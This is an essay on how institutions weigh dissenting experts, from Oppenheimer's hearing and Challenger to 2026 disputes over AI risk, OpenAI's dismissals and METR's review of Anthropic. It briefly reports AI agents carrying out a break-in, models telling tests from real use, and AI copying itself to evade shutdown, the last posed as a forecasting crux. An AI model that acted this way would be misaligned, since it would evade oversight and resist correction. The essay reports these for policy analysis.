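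Nichols dropped that ground and gave new weight to whether Oppenheimer had told the truth. The defence did not see his memorandum before the commissioners voted. According to Polenberg, Nichols and Robb still blamed Oppenheimer over the bomb but were afraid of antagonising scientists. Robb helped draft the memorandum and Strauss's opinion. He also rewrote Evans's dissent, because Gray thought Evans's draft would embarrass the board. Because the reasons changed at each stage and the decision did not, it is hard to believe that the decision rested on those reasons.

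### The case for the decision

The commissioners had a better argument against Oppenheimer than the charge about the hydrogen bomb. Early in 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him of a way to pass information to the Soviets. Oppenheimer refused, but he waited months to report it, then told an army officer a story he later called a fabrication, and withheld Chevalier's name until his superior ordered him to give it. He was still seeing Chevalier in December 1953. Nichols argued that Oppenheimer had either committed a crime by lying to the officer in 1943 or was now lying to the board. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and insisted on keeping Oppenheimer in charge of Los Alamos, testified that he would not clear him under the 1954 rules.

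Eugene Zuckert, a commissioner appointed by Truman, wrote that no single item in Oppenheimer's case would have decided it for him, but that together they exceeded "acceptable bounds". He said he had given no weight to Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb. Thomas Murray argued that the rules had to apply to the most eminent scientist as strictly as to anyone else. Officials also feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would investigate if they did nothing, and many of Oppenheimer's sympathisers at the time preferred the commission's hearing to a McCarthy investigation.

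The rules put the burden of proof on Oppenheimer, so a reasonable doubt was enough to deny him clearance. A less famous applicant with his record would probably have failed too. But the commission had known most of these facts when it cleared him in 1947, and even Gray and Morgan credited him with an unusual ability to keep secrets. The main things that had changed since then were his advice on the hydrogen bomb, the commission's chairman and the political climate.

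The commission did not need a hearing to protect secrets. The physicist I. I. Rabi told the board, "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him". The commission announced its decision 32 hours before Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire on 30 June. Oppenheimer bears some responsibility for the hearing, since he turned down the chance to leave quietly. He thought that accepting it would mean admitting he was unfit to serve.

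### What other advisers learned

*The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (2019) explains that governments need outside advisers because officials get candid advice only from people whose own positions are secure enough that they need not care how it is received. Oppenheimer kept such a position, as director of an institute in Princeton, even after his hearing, but the government still hurt him by taking away his clearance and publishing what he had said about his private life. The commission had promised the witnesses confidentiality, but it released the full transcript in June.

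Physics World's *What the movie Oppenheimer can teach today's politicians about scientific advice* argues that Robb's larger aim was a rule that scientists may build weapons but have no business advising on their use. Robb cited John Ericsson, the engineer who designed ironclad warships. Ericsson was a poor example because he had advised the Secretary of the Navy on strategy and written to President Lincoln about it.

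Nobody can count the objections that advisers kept to themselves after Oppenheimer's hearing. Scientists did not boycott weapons work, and Oppenheimer urged them not to resign. Hans Bethe, who had testified for him, went on advising presidents and opposing some of their weapons for decades. In 1955, however, the president of the University of Washington vetoed a week of lectures by Oppenheimer, so the damage extended beyond secret work. Well-known scientists with friends in government probably remained fairly outspoken. The hearing may have had more effect on people with less reputation and fewer connections, who would have left fewer records.

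The commission gave Oppenheimer its Fermi Award in 1963, and he died in 1967. On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) says the process was flawed and violated the commission's own regulations.

### Gofman and Tamplin on permitted radiation

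The commission's next well-known dissenters, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, studied the health effects of radiation at its own laboratory in Livermore. Federal guidelines then allowed the average American to receive a radiation dose of 0.17 rads a year from the peaceful uses of atomic energy. In October 1969 Gofman and Tamplin told a scientific meeting that this dose would cause at least 16,000 extra cases of cancer and leukaemia a year if everyone received it. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of that level.

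With about 200 million Americans, the total dose would have been 0.17 × 200 million, or 34 million person-rads a year. Their estimate therefore implied

16,000 / 34 million ≈ 470 cancers per million person-rads.

It also rested on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose.

In *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970), the commission rejected the claim that its standards were inadequate, quoting a speech by its chairman, Glenn Seaborg. Defenders of the guideline stressed, correctly, that nuclear plants exposed the public to only a tiny fraction of the permitted dose. This did not answer the complaint, because Gofman and Tamplin had calculated what would happen if people received the full dose. A stricter limit would also have been little burden to plants whose releases were already so far below the existing one.

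Gofman lost standing at work, by his own account. In an oral history that ORAU, a consortium of American universities, has put online, he says colleagues ostracised him and Tamplin and the commission imposed sanctions in 1972 for his public dissent. He returned to Berkeley, where he was a professor.

The argument itself went to a better forum, a National Academy of Sciences committee on low-level radiation. Calabrese, in *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy*, traces the committee to Gofman's Senate testimony in early 1970. The committee was not part of the agency under criticism, and it had new evidence. The Academy lists previously unavailable data from the body that followed survivors of the atomic bombs, and comments from scientists who answered a public appeal.

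In 1972 the committee accepted that harm should be treated as proportional to dose. It estimated that if everyone received the permitted dose, it would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and it judged the guideline unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin's figure was nearly three times the committee's best estimate, but they had counted cancer cases, not all of which are fatal. Their figure is supported by the rate that radiation-protection bodies now commonly assume, about 500 cancer deaths per million person-rems, which for this kind of radiation are the same as person-rads. Nobody has measured the effect directly at such low doses, and some scientists, including Calabrese, reject the assumption that harm is proportional to dose.

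In June 1971, before the committee reported, the commission proposed design rules intended to hold the dose to a nuclear plant's neighbours to about 1% of the existing limit for individuals. It conceded much of its critics' practical point while still disputing their science.

### The night before Challenger

Gofman and Tamplin could appeal to the Senate and wait two years for a committee, but the engineers who objected to launching the shuttle Challenger had only one evening. On 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast in Florida, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, held a telephone conference with NASA managers.

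The engineers worried about the rubber rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap, so hot gas might escape past it. The worst leak they had seen came on the coldest launch so far, when the joint was at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the joints were at least that warm.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F, so the link with temperature was unproven. He objected to Thiokol setting a new launch rule the night before a flight, and asked whether it wanted him to wait until April. The company's staff then conferred among themselves. Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, the engineers who knew the seals best, again argued for a delay. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on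 his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, voted to launch without polling the engineers.

Boisjoly later testified that the engineers had been asked to prove beyond doubt that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. There was too little data to prove either, so whichever side had the burden of proof was going to lose. The gap Feynman found between the engineers' and managers' risk estimates helps explain how the burden shifted, because a manager who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 will want strong evidence before stopping a launch.

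The engineers had stronger evidence than they showed. That evening both sides compared flights on which the seals had suffered damage. They left out the undamaged flights, which as a group were warmer. The presidential commission on the accident later found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

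(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003,

or about 1 in 300. This flatters the case a little, because it picks the dividing line after seeing the results. Still, anyone with the flight records could have worked it out in a few minutes. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

The presidential commission blamed a flawed process in which managers at one NASA centre did not tell the officials above them about Thiokol's objection. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that those managers had broken no rule. Over several years, engineers and managers had accepted a little more seal damage after each flight, fully documenting it, until damage looked normal. She called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that on the night before the launch, the managers applied NASA's usual requirement for numerical evidence,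 which the engineers could not meet.

Vaughan's account explains why experienced people saw nothing scandalous in the meeting before the Challenger launch, and why engineers who feared the cold had approved earlier flights. It fits less well with Boisjoly's testimony that reviews normally required engineers to show that a launch was safe, not that it was unsafe. If Vaughan is right, no one broke the rules, so punishing rule-breakers would not have prevented the accident. NASA would have needed different rules about who has to prove that a launch is safe or unsafe.

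### Formal routes for dissent

Two American agencies now have such rules, at least on paper. Since about 1980, employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have been able to challenge an established position by filing a "differing professional opinion". A panel of agency staff, including one member the employee may help choose, reviews the opinion and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal that decision to the agency's top official.

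In 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to a policy of letting reactors run with certain cracks in their steam generator tubes. In 2001 the agency's independent safety advisers found merit in several of his points. Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed a dissent in 2013 over the plant's resistance to earthquakes, and had lost both the review and the appeal by the autumn of 2014. In 2016 seven NRC engineers went outside the dissent process and petitioned their own agency, as any citizen may, about an electrical weakness in reactors, presumably because they expected more from a petition than from an internal filing.

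Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of possible damage to the wing. After the accident, NASA strengthened its route for objections. A dissenter and the manager concerned write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their two positions and their recommendations, which is close to what Mazur did by post in the power-line dispute. The statement then goes up the chain of command, as far as the head of the agency if necessary. NASA also has engineers and safety officers whose authority and funding do not come from the projects they check.

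In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse launching Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, heard them out but overruled them, explaining that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went safely, though that is weak evidence about the risk. NASA handled this dissent far better than it had in the Challenger conference, because the objection reached the person with authority and went on the record. Objecting also did not keep Scolese from becoming NASA's acting administrator three years later.

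Neither agency seems to publish regular figures on how often a formal dissent changes a decision. Such a rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because a low one could mean poor objections or stubborn managers, and a high one could mean that employees file only when they are sure to win. Information about what happened to the people who filed would be more useful.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

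On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. The three researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company told him it objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had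 removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", but gave no details of what the three had shared.

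Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI holds secrets that rivals and criminals would want, and an employee can break a confidentiality rule for a good cause. But an outsider cannot tell a real breach from a pretext, because the evidence is the confidential material itself. Oppenheimer's lawyers had the same trouble with the FBI files. An independent reviewer with access to the messages could test OpenAI's account by comparing them with the written policy and with what other staff had sent METR without punishment.

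OpenAI had already fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in 2024. The official reason was a document he had shared with outsiders months earlier. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* relays his account that the company told him it was firing him instead of warning him because of a separate memo he had written about security. The article's author had seen no denial.

The three researchers also wrote in their letter that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that had been integral to working at OpenAI (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). If they are right, the dismissals, whatever the reason for them, have made the silence of OpenAI's remaining safety staff less reassuring.

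### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing employees for reporting concerns if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their directors every quarter.

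Under the act, an employee who sues has to show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Oppenheimer had to dispel the government's doubts about him, whereas this rule would put most of the burden of proof on the employer.

The act protects employees only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power over the employee or authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to the public or to an outside evaluator such as METR. Going by Korbak's own account, the act may therefore not protect the conduct he lost his job over. It would also be hard to call routine work with an evaluator a report of a specific danger. Other California laws, however, protect employees who report suspected violations.

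From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports received under the act. The summaries will give outsiders some idea of how often safety staff at these companies go to the authorities, but they probably won't show how often the staff turn out to be right.

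## Expert panels, forecasters and outside evaluators: the dispute over AI risk

The safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 worked on a technology that some of its makers think could kill everyone. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the rival company Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in spring 2025 that AI had a 10–20% chance of taking over from people. In September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk.

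Some other experts are far more alarmed, and others doubt that such numbers mean anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They gave no probability of catastrophe.

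These estimates cover different outcomes over different periods, so an official cannot simply average them. Sceptics seldom publish a number, so any list of estimates makes the field look more worried than it is. Some experts think the exact figure hardly matters. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, said in 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

### The international panel

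Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominate an advisory panel, but the writers decide what goes in the report, which makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing.

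In 2025, the International AI Safety Report described three camps on whether people might lose control of AI systems: some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but so severe that it deserves attention. This summary in words is a fair way to record dissent, but an official cannot learn from it how many experts belong to each camp or what finding would move someone from one camp to another.

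A synthesis also makes no measurements of its own, though it can bring officials scattered results they would never have seen otherwise. The 2026 edition reported that AI models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a test may miss dangerous behaviour. It also reported that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Both findings affect how much anyone should trust a reassuring test result, whichever side is right.

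The panel has also had trouble keeping up with the field, which changed so quickly after the first edition that the panel issued two short updates in the autumn of 2025 instead of waiting for the second edition. Governments do not have to act on the findings, and Time reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

### From a veto to a law in California

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide whether to sign it. Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders that the bill was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Professors and students from the University of California and elsewhere signed a letter against it.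 Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that it would harm academic research and the sharing of open models.

Both sides had plenty of credentials, so credentials could not settle this. Interests were a little more informative. Li had founded a company backed in part by a firm lobbying against the bill, which was a reason to discount Li's opinion somewhat.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked Li, Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes and former state supreme court judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to advise him on a better approach. None of the four who had written in support of the bill was among the group's leaders.

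The working group published its final report in June 2025. Its members looked for measures that would make sense whether the chance of a catastrophe was high or low, and did not try to estimate that chance. They drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had known about harms long before the public did. They recommended that AI developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the state encourage outside testing and protect whistleblowers. They also wrote that evidence of some of the gravest risks had grown since their March draft.

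Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developer must not release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm | Developer must publish its safety framework and a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
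| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | A percentage of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation |

Asilomar's biologists had also found terms that people could accept without agreeing about the danger. But they set stricter precautions for riskier experiments, while SB 53 leaves the choice of precautions largely to the companies. A company must mainly publish its judgment about the risk and keep to it, whereas under SB 1047 it would have had to defend its judgment that the risk was reasonable.

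Unlike the international panel, the working group clearly influenced the decision. But legislators removed a requirement for audits from SB 53 before passing it, and audits were the part of the group's advice most likely to test the companies' claims. The incident reports may still supply new evidence, if companies notice their incidents and report them honestly.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

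To study the disagreement itself, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament in 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars, spent months trying to persuade each other about extinction risks. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers offered money for persuading others, but few people changed their minds.

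The institute followed this with a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg (2025) describes in the journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The institute recruited 11 people worried about AI, all experts in the field, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read and discussed each other's arguments and searched for cruxes. A good crux was a question that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answer would change their risk estimates for 2100.

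To see how a crux works, suppose that the question is whether AI systems will be able to copy themselves and evade shutdown before 2030. A worried participant thinks this 60% likely, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% if it happens and 12.5% if it does not. The participant's present estimate should then be

(0.6 × 25%) + (0.4 × 12.5%) = 20%.

A sceptic thinks the event is only 5% likely, and puts the risk at 1% if it happens and 0.07% if it does not. The sceptic's overall estimate is therefore about 0.12%. If the event happens, that estimate rises about eightfold, to 1%, but the worried participant's estimate also rises, to 25%. Both people have learned something, yet the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 24.

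The numbers in that example are invented, apart from the two totals, which are the groups' real final medians. The worried group began at 25% and ended at 20%, and the sceptics went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their changes were not due to the arguments they had heard. One of the best cruxes they found, close to the one in the example, was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

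The two groups were closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, such as through a collapse in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become powerful and whether people would have time to adapt. They also disagreed about the burden of proof, according to a summary of a Vox article on the study (Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024)). Sceptics thought that anyone predicting an unprecedented disaster should provide strong evidence, while the worried group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous until someone showed otherwise.

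The exercise is the most direct test so far of whether careful discussion brings the two sides together, and the discussion mostly failed to do so. The organisers picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so the results cannot show how widely experts differ. Every worried participant was an expert, so the effects of expertise and worry cannot be separated.

According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a check in September 2025 found that both groups in the 2022 tournament had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters had given the AI benchmark results that occurred an average probability of only 9.7%. This weakens the sceptics' case where it depended on slow progress. The benchmarks did not measure whether very capable AI would turn against people, so the results provide little evidence on that question.

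In the spring of 2026, the institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it happens this century. If the two groups now roughly agree on when such AI will arrive, any large remaining gap between their estimates of extinction risk would have to come mostly from different expectations of what the AI will do.

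### Whether officials should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to rely on personal judgment, but people's judgments differ enormously. An AI expert at the 75th percentile of the 2022 tournament gave 12%, at least 100 times the figure from a superforecaster at the 25th percentile.

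Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare disasters can be trusted, because nobody can detect a habit of overestimating them. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1% and so overstates the probability of rarer events. They calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

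That conclusion is too strong. Most of those forecasts are needed to average out the luck that comes from the forecasters answering different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest could be dropped because the two forecasters would answer them identically. A test of 1,000 rare events is difficult but not absurd. It would still not show that skill at predicting rare bankruptcies or earthquakes carries over to AI, which is the harder of their objections to answer.

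Separately from the statistics, they also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not such an explanation. This objection applies most strongly to burdensome measures, such as banning the release of open models.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defends the exercise on more modest grounds in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argues that both groups may be wrong, but that publishing their numbers lets anyone who disagrees say where and by how much.

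The legal case for using numbers predates the essay. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) argues that an official cannot avoid judging a risk by refusing to quantify it. Someone at a kerb can decline to estimate the chance of being hit but must still cross or wait, and that choice reflects a view of the danger. He recommends that American agencies give estimates of catastrophic risks with a full written justification, and he warns them against relying on the numbers alone.

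This argument works against anyone who treats an unknown risk as zero. It does not show that officials have a precise probability in mind, since permitting something is consistent with any estimate below some limit. He is also closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than he first appears, because they too want reasons and object mainly to numbers given without them.

How much the gap between the estimates matters depends on the decision. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, even the sceptics' 0.12% means nearly ten million expected deaths, so a cheap precaution would be worth taking on either group's estimate. Stopping AI development would mean giving up medicines and many other benefits, and a 167-fold difference in the estimated risk could easily change whether that is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that 0.12% is also a guess, and they are right. Kent's critics could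 have said the same about the collider estimates, although physicists in that dispute at least had a theory to argue about.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much better evidence on a narrower question, which was how much AI was speeding up AI development. The speedup matters because if a company's models help build their successors, people might have little time to notice a danger and respond.

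Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had recently revised the threshold. When it published the report in August, the company acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

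Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the arrangement as employee-like access and mentions a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

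On 5 November METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Different ways of calculating the change gave different answers:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have been a surprise |
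| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR's team was not unanimous. The 95% interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Anthropic staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up experiments in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

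METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If the rate of progress had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold therefore depends partly on whether the doubling must come from AI alone. It also depends on the baseline, because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Cotra thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

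### What the August report left out

METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. Anthropic said in the public version only that the factor was below two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

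The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold. No measurement in this dispute is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

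METR (2026) had already objected in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. An outside evaluator that reviews a company every few months can make it answer for a weak argument in a way that a single review cannot.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR may have prompted the change, though the company had already said in an earlier version that it might meet the threshold very soon.

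The procedure brought new evidence, some of which seems to have surprised people who knew the subject well. The scores of unreleased models made it hard to maintain that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could argue this. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Two months of argument in the forecasting exercise had changed few people's minds, which suggests that the participants needed data more than further argument.

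### Evidence that nobody else may see

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it redacted heavily. METR's evaluators wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had removed most of the evidence they found most informative. They could say that they had seen measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but not what these showed. They wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

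The company said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's concern is serious because publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the danger under study. But the details are also commercially valuable, and an outsider cannot tell which motive led to a particular deletion.

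Anthropic seems to have kept more secret when it gave reviewers more access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of another part of the August report, relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing, perhaps because there was less in it to protect. In the later assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

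METR disclosed these limits and a few of its own. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. The Lewis group had no such worry when it criticised the reactor study, because the regulator had appointed it and the calculations were already public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full assessment. Officials could then check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to rival companies, if they kept them secret.

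News reports left out some of the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It omitted the qualification "well-specified tasks" and the range from 1.3 to 3. CERN's assurances had similarly become firmer as they passed from one committee to the next, though that change made the risk seem smaller rather than larger.

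### Who would have to prove the danger in court

The burden of proof matters a great deal when even an evaluation like METR's leaves the central number so uncertain. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would have let the government block an AI model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

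Requiring a court order would help guard against mistaken or vindictive officials, because a judge would make them produce evidence before they stopped a product that hundreds of millions of people might use. But it is hard to prove that a danger is "imminent" when it is a gradual loss of control, or a weapon that someone might build next year. The government would also need evidence held mostly by the company. Under that standard, the Thiokol engineers could not have stopped the Challenger launch, and the critics of gain-of-function research could not have stopped any experiments.

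A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have required developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing a system, and fined them at least $1 million a day for releasing one without complying. Companies would have had to provide information before release, instead of officials having to find it afterwards. But the bill would also have delayed harmless systems and given a great deal of power to whoever ran the tests.

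On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reports. They asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The opponents of CERN's collider had failed because American judges considered their fear speculative. The AI plaintiffs have better material because they can quote the companies' own leaders on the danger, whereas Wagner had mostly his own arguments to set against those of the physicists. They may still lack standing, because a private plaintiff under the state's main unfair-competition law must have lost money or property. A judge who dismissed the case on that ground would not have to assess the risk.

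### The president's change of tone

President Donald Trump's public position shifted during the same autumn. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

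It is hard to connect any of this with a procedure for weighing expert opinion. The second International AI Safety Report had been out for seven months when Trump used the word "hoax", and METR published its assessment a month after he announced the task force. Public alarm is a more likely influence. Attention to AI risk rose sharply in September after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, and congressional elections were only weeks away. Truman also hurried his decision on the hydrogen bomb when stories began to appear in the press, but he had already asked three officials for a recommendation.
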